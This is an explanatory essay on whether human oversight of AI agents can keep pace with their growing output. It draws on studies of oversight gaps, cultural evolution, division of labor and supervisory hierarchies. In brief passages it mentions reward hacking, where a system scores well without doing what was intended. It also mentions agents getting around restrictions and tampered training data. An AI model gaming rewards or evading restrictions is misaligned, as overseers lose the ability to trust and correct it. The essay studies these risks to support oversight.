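# Can Institutions and Culture Let Human Oversight Keep Pace with AI?

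## What would it mean for human oversight to keep pace with AI?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means understanding what an AI system is doing and stepping in when it goes wrong. Regulation relies heavily on it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk AI systems and be able to detect and address anomalies. In its risk management framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asks organizations to define and document how they will do so. Both rest on the assumption that reviewers can still scrutinize what they approve, however much of it there is. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on the review of AI output, states this assumption explicitly.

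AI agents have put that assumption in doubt. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps. It can write code or run experiments around the clock, and one person can start many agents at once. Their output has begun to exceed what people can read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical employees at the AI company would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists failures that organizations should plan for, including oversight that saturates before people can intervene. The question is whether people's ability to supervise can grow as fast as the work that needs supervising.

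### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which studies the use of AI to carry out AI research, offers the most usable definitions. It defines oversight of a process as the extent to which a person or organization understands the process and exercises informed control over it to get the outputs they want, for instance by reviewing AI-written work for errors. A manager who understands an AI agent's plan therefore lacks oversight if they have no authority to stop the agent, or if they have that authority but cannot tell when to use it.

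Oversight demand is the amount of oversight that the work needs. It rises with the volume of the work, with the rate of errors in it and with the harm an error can do. Oversight capacity is the ability to meet that demand: expertise, staff time, monitoring tools, access and authority. Oversight achieved is what people in fact carry out. The quantity of interest is then

oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved.

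The formula subtracts oversight achieved rather than oversight capacity, because a company can employ the experts and own the tools but still skip the checks to save money or time, or through negligence. People weigh safety against speed and cost differently, so Chan and colleagues do not specify how much oversight is enough. They track only whether demand is rising or falling.

These terms also apply outside AI research. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital where an AI tool marks suspected bleeding on head scans. Demand depends on the number of scans, how often the tool misses a bleed and how much a missed bleed harms the patient. Capacity consists of the senior radiologists who audit diagnoses, the hours the hospital gives them, the software that flags likely mistakes and the safety officer who watches for a decline in the tool's accuracy. Oversight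 achieved is the auditing those radiologists complete on a busy night.

More automation can narrow the gap. Researchers who no longer write routine code have more time for oversight. AI systems leave logs and written reasoning that make their work easier to audit than a colleague's, and an employer can monitor an agent continuously, which human employees would not accept. AI tools might also do some of the oversight better or more cheaply than people, and more capable systems might make fewer errors than people do. Chan and colleagues compare this to high-level programming languages, which let developers write far more complex software than they could in machine code, while the software still behaves roughly as they intended.

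The same paper gives as many reasons to expect a wider gap. Automated research may produce results that people struggle to understand, for example because they rest on new mathematics. Companies may employ fewer researchers, leaving fewer people to check the work, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge of the code that they need to notice errors. Decisions could end up with a handful of people whom nobody else checks. Demand for oversight may also rise, because agents produce more experiments and code per hour and, if AI progress speeds up, each decision to train a new model carries higher stakes. Some errors may come from tampered training data or from reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Automation also frees up working hours, but the effect is uncertain because a company can use them to build more capable AI, which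 would raise demand again.

Chan and colleagues do not estimate which set of effects is larger, because companies have published little of the data needed to tell. Of the fourteen metrics they propose, the most direct measure of the gap would be the share of AI-generated work that turns out to have defects, broken down by how much oversight each piece received. They rate it among the most laborious for a company to collect.

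### Oversight and direct control

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight, terms that writers on AI often use interchangeably. In the paper's usage, control acts before or during a system's operation and aims to prevent failure. For example, engineers fix the limits of a fuel injector pump in advance because it runs too fast for anyone to supervise. Oversight happens afterwards or at the level of management and policy, as when a board oversees a company without running it. It includes audits of past decisions, accident reports and the right to appeal an automated judgment to a person.

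Manheim and Homewood distinguish oversight from control, whereas Chan and colleagues make informed control part of oversight. The broader definition suits a question about keeping pace, because an overseer who can only watch an AI system does not help people keep up with it. Manheim and Homewood themselves accept that oversight meant to prevent harm depends on some means of control. Their distinction is still useful because it shows why oversight should not be measured by the number of decisions that people personally make. An overseer who understands a system well enough to detect failures, and can then act, can leave nearly all decisions to it, while a person whose job is to approve each decision may oversee nothing. Manheim and Homewood describe systems that include a human as a formality, with no provision for that person's judgment. Gaube and colleagues worry about the same arrangement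 because it gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to prevent it.

### What an overseer has to do

Supervising an agent involves three tasks. Checking outputs means judging the finished work, such as whether the code runs or the contract says what the client wanted. Monitoring conduct means following how the agent does the work, including which files it opens and whether it gets around a restriction. Choosing goals and limits means deciding what the agent should try to achieve, what it may not touch and when it must ask.

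For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, including 12 at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers configured their agents before giving them a task, planned the work jointly with them, watched them in real time and reviewed the results. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some found agent-written code so hard to review that they took passing tests as a guarantee of correctness, although earlier research cited in the paper had found patches that passed their tests but did not work. The interviews show that some experienced developers take such shortcuts despite knowing the technology's weaknesses, but the sample is too small and too concentrated in one company to show how common this is.

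Checking outputs, however thoroughly, also misses some problems. An agent can reach the right answer in the wrong way, as in reward hacking, and then the problem is visible only in how it behaved. But the tools for monitoring that behavior are poor. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that companies and regulators tell users to review, audit and double-check, while the products offer almost nothing to help them do it.

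The tasks grow at different rates, so people can keep up with one and fall behind on another. Checking grows with the amount of finished work, and monitoring grows with the number of steps behind that work. Limits scale much better, because one rule that bars agents from deleting a company's customer records covers a thousand agents as easily as one. But somebody has to think of the rule beforehand, and Manheim and Homewood argue that designers cannot do this reliably for a system whose setting changes or whose range of action has no clear boundary.

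### When demand doubles faster than capacity

A small calculation shows what keeping pace requires. Suppose the work needing review doubles every six months, review capacity doubles every year, and the two start out equal. Suppose also that reviewers use all their capacity.

| Time elapsed | Work needing review | Review capacity | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 6 months | 2 | 1.4 | 71% |
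| 1 year | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 18 months | 8 | 2.8 | 35% |
| 2 years | 16 | 4 | 25% |

If the work quadruples each year and review capacity only doubles, the share of work that can be reviewed halves every year. Starting from full coverage, three quarters of the work goes unreviewed after two years, even though capacity has quadrupled, which most institutions would regard as a great success. After five years, only about 3% of the work is reviewed.

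The growth rates in this illustration are invented, but a six-month doubling is plausible. The number of code changes merged per day at Anthropic rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to over 30,000 in September, according to Anthropic (2026). The calculation also treats every item as equally dangerous. Reviewers who can identify and read the most dangerous quarter of the work will catch far more than a quarter of the harm.

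The share of work that gets checked depends on how many items need review, how many hours each one takes, and how many hours the reviewers have. If reviewing every item would take more hours than the reviewers have, some work goes unchecked. People can raise the share in five ways: by adding overseers, organizing them better, enabling each one to check more per hour, reducing the amount that needs checking, or slowing AI down.

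Adding overseers is the most obvious way to keep pace, and perhaps the slowest, because experts take years to train. Review was under strain before AI added to it. *Flow-by-Flow* notes that the number of scientific articles was growing faster than the number of active researchers before generative AI came into wide use.

The same people oversee AI more effectively when their work is better organized. Gaube and colleagues describe a division of labor in which an operator watches individual outputs, a specialist takes the borderline cases, developers study the system's behavior over longer periods, and a compliance officer makes sure the operators and developers talk to each other.

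Most hopes for AI assistance rest on checking more work per hour, but the time saved per task can be misleading. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a team whose tasks arrive at random and who handle each one by hand or with AI. AI lowers the average human time per task, but some of its failures come back later as rework, and a few of these take so much attention that the average wait across the whole workflow can increase. In the model, AI lets an overloaded team keep up only if it reduces the total human attention the work requires, including later corrections, and the team uses it for a large enough fraction of tasks. This is a mathematical result, not an observation of real teams, but it identifies total human attention as the right thing to measure.

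People can reduce what needs checking by building more reliable systems, using AI for less dangerous purposes, or capping how much anyone may submit. *Flow-by-Flow* favors the cap, arguing that any filter judging content must be either an AI, which is prone to the same fabrications the review is meant to catch, or a person, whose time is scarce.

Pacing means deliberately slowing or limiting AI development so that safety work and oversight can keep up. In the calculation, pacing lengthens the doubling time, which a one-time improvement does not change. A reform that made reviewers four times as productive would restore full coverage at the two-year mark, but coverage would fall back to a quarter two years later. Coverage holds steady only if capacity also doubles every six months or the work slows to one doubling a year.

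### The optimistic argument

Most of these levers belong to institutional and cultural augmentation, which means raising what people can do together through knowledge, training, norms, organization and tools, without changing their biology. Biological enhancement would change their biology through genetic selection, drugs or brain implants. Genetic changes in particular would come far too late for the race in the table, since a child born today won't be able to review AI work for about two decades, while an institution can sometimes change its rules within months.

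Two older ideas explain why people expect much from augmentation. Cumulative culture is the way people pass on and improve knowledge and skills over generations, until the result exceeds what anyone could invent alone. The division of cognitive labor means that knowledge and judgment are split among specialists who rely on one another, as a surgeon relies on a pharmacist. Scalable oversight, a newer idea from AI research, is a family of methods meant to let weaker supervisors, usually with AI help, judge the work of stronger systems.

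The optimistic argument is that human oversight can improve fast enough to keep up with the AI systems it supervises. Over tens of thousands of years, human capability grew enormously with little change in the brain, because people accumulated culture, specialized and built institutions. On this view, the same means can raise people's collective ability to supervise AI, and AI itself can now speed up the process.

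*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) starts from nearly the opposite premise. In its model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and knowledge accumulate, while the cost of verifying the result stays tied to human time and experience, a limit the paper calls biological. If that is right, better institutions can lower the cost of verification but cannot make it fall as fast as the cost of automation. Optimists have to show that the limit lies less in the individual brain than in how people organize, teach and equip one another.

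## How did human capability grow without better brains?

The optimistic argument starts from how quickly human capability grew. People went from foraging to cities, vaccines and spaceflight in ten thousand years, or only about 400 generations, which is far too fast for genetic changes in the brain to explain.

Human capability grew without better brains only in the recent past. Over the last two million years, the human brain roughly tripled in size. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* describes the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that culture drove this growth. As useful know-how accumulated, natural selection favored people who could learn and store more of it. Cooking changed the body in a similar way. It starts to break food down before we eat it, so humans have smaller stomachs than expected for primates of their size. Henrich argues that genetic and cultural evolution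 have been entwined for more than a million years, and rejects the older view that genetic evolution stopped about 50,000 years ago and culture then took over. Bigger brains therefore help explain how humans became able to accumulate culture, but not what they did with that ability in the last few hundred generations.

### How culture accumulates

According to Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, the foragers of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, made bone-tipped arrows in a 14-step process that used seven tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials. Small errors could badly affect how the arrow performed. No young arrow maker worked out the whole process alone. He had to copy someone closely, because forgetting one step can make the other steps useless.

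Children are good at learning from others very early. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On problems about space, quantity and cause, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right. On social problems, such as copying a solution that someone had just demonstrated, the children got about 74% right and the apes about a third. The comparison somewhat favors the children, since the apes had to learn from another species. Still, it suggests that toddlers differ from apes less in physical reasoning than in their ability to learn from others.

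Copying alone would preserve only what people already know. Skills improve when learners choose whom to copy. If they copy the best hunter or weaver, lucky accidents and successful experiments spread, while worse techniques die out.

Many new techniques also come from combining old ones. The traditional sledges of the Khanty, a Siberian people, could not withstand the stress of being pulled by snowmobiles. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, describe how one Khanty maker built a stronger sledge by borrowing features from Russian horse-drawn ones, and other communities then copied it. Famous advances also draw on existing ideas. Different people independently came up with calculus, the telephone and natural selection, and Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, take this as a sign that the ideas behind these advances were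 already circulating.

Techniques can improve without anyone knowing why they work. People who copy whoever gets the best results will pass on a good recipe even when their explanation of it is wrong. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024) reviews two decades of experiments, including some in which results improved from one participant to the next without an accurate understanding of the cause. This helps people make arrows, but it is a problem for oversight, which by definition includes understanding. A reviewer can inherit a checklist that works without learning how to tell when it has stopped working.

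Henrich and Muthukrishna call a population of connected learners a collective brain. They expect it to innovate faster when it has more members, when those members think in different ways and pass knowledge on well, and, up to a point, when they have more contact with one another.

### Henrich's model

Henrich's 2004 paper gives a formula for the effect of population size. Each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Learners typically fall short by α. Their results vary because they make different mistakes and guesses, and β measures this spread. A few learners happen to surpass the person they copied, and the next generation copies the best of them.

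The model assumes that learners' results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually good results. On this curve the average lies 0.577β above the most common result, so the average learner ends up α − 0.577β below the person copied. But that person was the best of N, and the best of N results lies on average β ln N above the group's average, where ln is the natural logarithm. Subtracting the loss from the head start gives

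change in average skill per generation = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

The skill improves when N exceeds e^(α/β − 0.577), where α/β measures how hard the skill is to pass on.

| Difficulty of the skill (α/β) | Learners needed to keep it from declining |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 8 | 1,674 |
| 9 | 4,550 |
| 12 | about 91,400 |

Each additional point of difficulty multiplies the number of learners needed to keep a skill from declining by about 2.7. A population that shrinks from 4,000 learners to 1,000 will therefore keep improving a skill of difficulty 7 but gradually lose one of difficulty 8.

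The benefit of adding learners is logarithmic, so doubling their number adds 0.69β to the change in skill per generation, whether the population grows from 1,000 to 2,000 or from one million to two million. Better teaching can help much more. For a skill of difficulty 8, halving the loss in copying has the same effect as multiplying the number of learners by 55. If anything similar holds for supervising AI, improving how overseers learn may help more than recruiting many more of them, though the model was built for crafts such as net making and its parameters for reviewing AI work are unknown. Improvement also depends on some variation in copying, because if everyone copied perfectly, α and β would both be zero and the skill would never improve.

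### The Tasmanian dispute

Henrich built the model to explain Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. At Rocky Cape, an archaeological site, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago. Three thousand years later there were 15, and then the bone tools disappeared. Stone tools improved slightly, which fits the model's prediction that a shrinking population loses hard skills and keeps easy ones. Henrich starts with an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians, leaves out children and older people, and assumes that men and women learned different crafts, which gives about 800 learners for any one skill. For a group that size, the formula gives a ceiling of difficulty 7.3.

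Some archaeologists had argued that Tasmanians gave up certain tools because they no longer needed them in their climate. Henrich responds that the Fuegians, who lived in a similar but colder place, kept bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing. There were at least twice as many Fuegians as Tasmanians, and they stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute the record of what Tasmanians lost. They argue that bone points are the only artifact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Tasmanians may never have had the other items on Henrich's list, as he partly concedes. Bone points were also easy to make, by breaking a long bone and grinding the end on a rough surface. After giving them up, Tasmanians still made woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which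 are harder to make. This is a serious problem for the model, which predicts that the hardest skills are lost first. In their reply, Henrich and colleagues leave the Tasmanian evidence to a separate paper, adding only that a tool should be considered together with the set of tools and skills it belongs to. For instance, Tasmanians may have used bone tools to make warm clothing, and the sewing may have been the difficult skill. That is possible, but it makes Tasmania more an illustration of the model than evidence for it.

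The critics also dispute the assumption that everyone copies the best performer. In small societies children learn mainly from their parents, and simulations in which people copy only their parents, or only the majority, show no link between population size and skill. Henrich and colleagues reply that the original paper covered this. If learners copy the best performer only a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the whole formula is multiplied by p, which leaves the threshold unchanged. Field studies suggest that p is above zero. Among the Aka, foragers in central Africa, boys learn most skills from their parents but learn hunting from great elephant hunters. Their reply is enough to defend the threshold, although a small p means that skills improve very slowly.

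### Do larger populations have better tools?

Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) compared the fishing tools of ten societies in Oceania, where the sea limits contact and makes populations easier to count. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Hawaii had 250 times as many people but only five and a half times as many kinds of tool, so here too adding people brought steeply diminishing returns.

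Ten societies is a small sample, and other comparisons have turned out differently. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation. Only two supported population size, one of them Kline and Boyd's. Four found that toolkits varied only with environmental risk, such as the risk of running out of food. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2019) also favors risk, on the grounds that extra parts make a tool more efficient, and argues that Henrich's mechanism would need implausibly high levels of skill.

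Henrich and colleagues reply that the count of failures is inflated because several of the studies use nearly the same data and one contains no empirical test. They mainly object that the studies used census figures, while the theory concerns the number of people who share knowledge. A band of 50 foragers that regularly meets its neighbors may share knowledge with thousands of people. The objection is fair, but it also weakens the theory by making it hard to refute, since researchers can rarely measure how many people share knowledge.

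The evidence is better for farmers and herders. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) studied 40 such groups and found that larger ones had more varied and complex toolkits, even after allowing for risk. The 2016 critique, which Collard also co-wrote, offers another explanation for such correlations. Larger societies have more specialists, and a full-time blacksmith can master techniques that someone who also farms and builds houses cannot. If so, population size matters because it makes specialization possible, not because a larger group contains a more gifted individual.

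For industrial societies, Henrich and Muthukrishna cite a study by Winkler and colleagues of US patents between 1880 and 1940. More populous counties produced more patents per person, and the effect was stronger where residents' surnames were more varied, which the researchers treated as a sign of diverse backgrounds. People with the same surname also patented more when they lived in more diverse counties. Patents are closer than fishhooks to the knowledge needed to supervise AI, but patent counts measure new ideas and give little evidence of how well anyone checked them.

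### Laboratory experiments

Experiments, unlike archaeology, can control who learns from whom. *Sociality influences cultural complexity* (Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues, 2014) reports experiments in which participants passed a skill down ten laboratory "generations". In one, beginners learned to use an image editor by studying the work of either one or five people from the previous generation. Skill improved over the generations only among those with five examples. Another experiment began with participants trained as experts in knot tying. Skill declined in both conditions, but faster when each learner could see only one predecessor.

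*Bigger groups make better tools*, from Science News Explores, describes a 2013 experiment on group size by Derex and colleagues. They put 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 and showed them how to draw an arrowhead and a fishing net in a computer game. The net was more complex and earned more. Over 15 rounds, players could learn from others in their group. By the end, 8 of the 15 pairs had fallen back on drawing only arrowheads, compared with 1 of the 12 groups of 16.

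*Group size and cultural complexity* (Andersson and Read, 2014) reanalyzed the data and concluded that larger groups did worse than expected for their size. *Derex et al. reply* (Derex, 2014) estimated that a player alone would have an 80% chance of using only the simple tool at the end. If players acted independently, at least one person would still make nets in 36% of pairs and 97% of groups of 16. The observed results did not differ significantly from these predictions, and group size had no significant effect on an individual's chance of making nets. Larger groups kept the skill because at least one member was likely to have it. An organization can retain expertise in the same way, but it gains little if the expert is not the person reviewing the work.

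*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) reports the opposite result from an experiment with 543 students and paper planes. Over eight generations, flight distance rose by 1.21 meters when each participant saw one predecessor's plane, but did not reliably improve when they saw two or four. The results probably differ because participants in the earlier experiments could use scores to pick out the best performer and ignore the rest, while Fay and colleagues made everyone look at every plane. The more planes people saw, the less accurately they copied, which corresponds to a higher α in Henrich's model. More examples help only if learners can easily tell which ones to study, and reviewers with too much AI output to read face a similar difficulty.

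More contact is not always better either. Derex and Boyd had participants develop a virtual remedy for a virus, and Electronic Specifier's *More connectivity does not always lead to more complex technology* reports that fully connected groups did not always produce the most advanced results. When everyone can see everyone else's work, a group may settle early on a mediocre solution. Henrich and Muthukrishna give the electric car as a historical example. Over a third of the cars made in the United States in 1900 were electric, but after Ford's Model T arrived in 1908, they largely vanished from American roads for a century.

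In 2024 Derex and colleagues asked whether groups in such experiments achieve anything that individuals could not. They had 570 people combine items into new inventions. Individuals who worked in four 25-minute sessions on separate days did better than chains of four people and groups of two or four. Groups duplicated effort, and each handover in a chain lost information. The result shows that sharing knowledge has drawbacks, and that a capable individual with enough time can beat a small team. It does not undermine the historical argument, because an hour or two in a laboratory cannot reproduce knowledge that takes longer than a lifetime to build.

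Laboratory tasks are also artificial. The closest thing to a field test comes from Tonga, where women were learning a difficult weaving technique. According to Henrich and colleagues' summary, Bell (2015) found that the learners' results followed the Gumbel curve and used them to estimate α and β. With those values, skill could plausibly decline if the teachers were not good enough. The technique had disappeared from Tonga after European contact, and its reconstruction began with a tattered museum specimen.

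### How fast did culture grow?

Human capability grew very slowly for most of history. Africans were carving barbed bone points about 89,000 years ago. The bow and arrow took several thousand years to spread through North America, and Aboriginal Australians never invented it. Decline was gradual too. In Tasmania, bone tools dwindled for more than 4,000 years before they disappeared.

Henrich's formula gives the change in skill per step, and a step can be one season rather than a human generation if the same toolmakers look at one another's work and try again. Skill can therefore grow faster without any change in the people if they compare results more often, see more examples or lose less in copying. But with a fixed number of learners, the model adds the same amount of skill at each step. Shorter steps speed up that growth but do not turn it into repeated doubling, which is how the volume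 of AI work has been growing.

Writing, which is about 5,000 years old, let people learn from others who were far away or dead, and meant they didn't have to remember every step. Printing with movable type, which began in Europe around 1450, made copies cheap and nearly identical, so readers in different cities could find and correct the same error. In the model's terms, writing and printing both raised N and lowered α. Mass schooling lowered α further by making teaching a profession. Teenagers now take a year or two to learn calculus, which occupied some of the best mathematicians of the seventeenth century.

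Better connections between people had effects within years or decades. In 1840 Britain let anyone mail a letter for a penny, and Henrich told Harvard Magazine that a spike in innovation followed. He also says that IQ scores in rural American towns rose dramatically in the early twentieth century when schools, roads and railroads linked the towns to the rest of the country. The article gives no figures for either effect, and towns that gained a railroad probably changed in other ways.

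Even these faster gains are slow compared with a workload that doubles every six months. A school reform takes a decade or more to produce trained adults, and in ten years such a workload would double twenty times. Cheap postage worked sooner because it connected people who already had something to tell each other.

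## What do specialization and organization add, and what do they cost?

Connecting people is useful because each of them knows things that the others don't. The economist Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that the central problem of any economy is how to use knowledge that nobody has in full. Much of it concerns local and temporary circumstances, such as which machine is standing idle or which cargo ship is about to sail half empty. A central office cannot gather this knowledge as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should decide, as long as they also learn what they need to know about the rest of the economy.

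In a market, prices coordinate people's decisions. If a source of tin is lost, the price rises and tens of thousands of users cut back, though hardly any of them know why. Some switch to substitutes, which then become scarcer, and the adjustment spreads through the economy without anyone directing it.

People who supervise AI agents face Hayek's problem of dispersed knowledge, but they have no equivalent of prices to solve it. An agent that has worked on a program for hours has picked up details that a summary for its supervisor leaves out, and the supervisor can't look up a price to learn whether the work is correct. Supervisors must understand the work they approve to exercise oversight, whereas a manufacturer can respond well to a rise in the price of tin without knowing the cause.

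### A ship's navigation team

Small teams can combine knowledge without prices. Hutchins (1995), in *Cognition in the Wild*, studied how sailors on the bridge of a US Navy ship work out its position near land. Lookouts on each side of the ship sight landmarks and report their bearings. Another sailor writes the bearings down, and a plotter draws them as lines on a chart. The ship is where the lines cross. The team repeats this as the ship moves.

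Hutchins treats the sailors and their instruments as a single computing system, with abilities that no member has alone. The tools matter as much as the people. A chart records the results of years of surveying, and a plotter can solve a trigonometry problem by lining up a ruler on it instead of calculating.

Researchers who recorded such teams found surprisingly high rates of error, but the teams caught and corrected nearly all of them themselves. The plotting method helps because two bearings are enough to fix a position, so a third acts as a check. If the three lines do not meet near a single point, somebody has misread or misheard something. Experience also helps. *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*, a summary of Hutchins's study, describes teams of up to ten people who move through increasingly difficult jobs, so senior sailors supervise work they have done themselves.

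Such a team can also reorganize quickly if its members already have the necessary skills. When a breakdown disabled an important navigational instrument as one ship was entering harbor, the team had to find another way to work while the ship was still moving. After a chaotic period, it settled into a new division of labor, much of which nobody had planned.

### Dividing up a search

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Kitcher (1990) asked how scientists should divide their effort when they mostly agree on which method is best. In his example, chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule can either study X-ray images or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that X-rays give an individual the better chance. If every chemist therefore chooses X-rays, the whole community fails if that method fails.

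Kitcher supposes that each method has a ceiling p, which is its chance of success with unlimited workers. With n workers the chance is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where k measures how quickly the method responds to effort, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. With N chemists in all, the community does best when the number using X-rays is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k,

where p₁ is the ceiling for X-rays and p₂ the ceiling for models. Suppose there are 100 chemists, k is 0.1, and the ceilings are 60% and 30%. If everyone uses X-rays, the chance of success is 60%. If 53 use X-rays and 47 build models, it is 89%.

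Chemists who only want to win a prize come close to this split without any direction, because each has a smaller chance of winning with a crowded method. In the example they would divide 68 to 32, which lowers the community's chance of success by less than one percentage point. Self-interest works less well when a method needs many workers before it produces much. Nobody gains by switching to it alone, so a large community can get stuck on the other method. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors can help because they can move a whole group at once.

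These results depend on their assumptions. In *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) found errors in Weisberg and Muldoon's later argument for diversity and showed that deliberately seeking novel approaches need not be the best strategy. Still, Kitcher's example gives reviewers of AI work a reason not to all rely on the same check, even the best one. Some can read the code while others run tests or monitor what the agent does.

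The example also assumes that chemists will recognize a correct answer when somebody finds it. In oversight, recognizing the correct answer is the hard part. Specialists who search in parallel produce more answers, but somebody still has to judge them.

### What coordination costs

*The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (Becker and Murphy 1994, first published in 1992) argues that specialization in modern economies is more often limited by the cost of combining specialists than by the size of the market, which Adam Smith thought was the main limit. In a larger team, each member gets a smaller share of the result and so has more reason to shirk. More people can also hold up the rest, and miscommunication is more likely.

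In their model,

net output per member = B(H, n) − C(n),

where n is the size of the team and H is general knowledge. The benefit B rises with n because each member can concentrate on fewer tasks. The coordination cost C rises too, and the best size is the one at which adding another member raises both by the same amount. Suppose the benefit is 10√n and the cost is 0.5n. The best team then has 100 members. If the cost doubles to n, the best team has only 25. Trust between members and reliable contracts lower the cost and so allow more specialization.

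Becker and Murphy use pediatricians as an example. A doctor who treated only one childhood disease would know more about it, but parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several such doctors. Most pediatricians therefore treat a wide range of illnesses, and narrow specialists handle conditions such as cancer and liver disease, which take extensive knowledge to detect and treat. Dividing the review of AI work among experts in security, privacy and law creates the same difficulty, because somebody has to recognize which expert a piece of work needs. A fault may also involve two fields, and the expert in each may see only part of the problem.

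More knowledge makes specialization more worthwhile despite these costs. Becker and Murphy estimate that no more than 15% of physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75% of American physicians in recent years.

### The burden of knowledge

As knowledge accumulates, it also takes longer to learn. Jones (2009) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* that each generation of innovators has more to master before it can add anything. They can study longer or specialize more narrowly, but either choice reduces what one person can achieve, so they rely more on teams. In a large dataset on inventors, Jones found that age at first invention, specialization and teamwork had all increased over time. Larger teams bring the coordination costs that Becker and Murphy describe.

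Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research it takes to keep technology improving. They defined research productivity as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. The density of computer chips doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, but by the end each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chips therefore fell by about 6.8% a year. It fell by about 5% a year for crop yields and at a similar rate for reductions in deaths from cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85% of the companies they studied.

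Across the US economy, research effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s while productivity growth slowed somewhat, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews further evidence from other studies that technological improvement takes ever more research.

The measure is demanding, because it counts research productivity as constant only if the same number of researchers can sustain the same percentage growth. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate title would be about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. That is the right standard for overseeing a workload that keeps doubling. Chips show that people can keep doubling a technical capacity for decades, but only by constantly adding researchers. Each doubling took two years, four times as long as the six months in the earlier illustration. These figures concern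 discovery, and checking may not get harder at the same rate. But better methods of checking are also discoveries, and the people who develop them may face the same diminishing returns.

### Managing by exception

Organizations usually use hierarchy to limit the effort of coordinating. A group of 100 people contains 4,950 pairs who might need to talk. If everyone except the leader reports to one other person, 99 links are enough to connect them all.

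A hierarchy also reduces the number of people who need expert training. In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano published a model in which production creates problems, some common and some rare. Workers learn to solve the common ones and pass the others to a manager, who solves some and passes the rest further up. Training every worker to handle rare problems would be wasteful because each would seldom use the training, whereas a few experts who receive rare problems from everybody use it all the time.

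The drawback is that experts spend time on questions, including those they turn out to be unable to answer. In the model, if communication takes less time, workers learn less and ask more, and each manager serves more of them. If learning gets easier, workers solve more problems themselves and ask less often, which also lets each manager serve more of them.

Some evidence comes from American law firms, where senior lawyers take on the difficult questions and leave routine work to associates. Garicano and Hubbard, in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, fitted a related model to data on lawyers' earnings and firms, and estimated that hierarchy raises the industry's output by at least 30%. *Hierarchies, Specialization, and the Utilization of Knowledge*, which uses 1992 census data on thousands of law offices, attributes such gains to increasing returns, because learning something takes the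 same effort however often a lawyer uses it. A 30% gain is large for an industry, but a workload that doubles every six months grows by that much in about ten weeks.

The model also gives a simple formula for how many subordinates one person can supervise. Suppose each subordinate passes up q exceptions per hour and each exception takes the supervisor t hours. With s subordinates, the supervisor needs s × q × t hours of work for every hour that passes. Since only one hour is available, s × q × t can be at most 1, and the largest possible span is

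s = 1/(q × t).

If each subordinate raises two exceptions an hour and each exception takes three minutes (0.05 hours), one subordinate takes up a tenth of the supervisor's time, so the span is ten. If each subordinate's output rises tenfold and the same share of it needs attention, q rises to 20 and the span falls to one.

In practice the span has to be smaller, because exceptions are not evenly spaced. If they arrive at random and vary in length, a supervisor with nine such subordinates takes an average of 30 minutes to resolve a three-minute exception, because the exception spends most of that time waiting for attention. With five subordinates, the average is six minutes. A half-hour delay is acceptable if an agent has paused to ask permission, but too long if it is deleting the wrong files.

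### Why more layers are not enough

A hierarchy can make one person at the top responsible for any number of agents, but the number of supervisors still grows in proportion to the number of agents. Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents and every supervisor has a span of ten. It needs 3,000 supervisors for the agents, 300 to supervise those, then 30, then 3, which makes about 3,300. In general, N agents and a span of s require about N/(s − 1) supervisors. Extra layers add few people, but they don't shrink the bottom layer, which contains nine tenths of the supervisors in this example.

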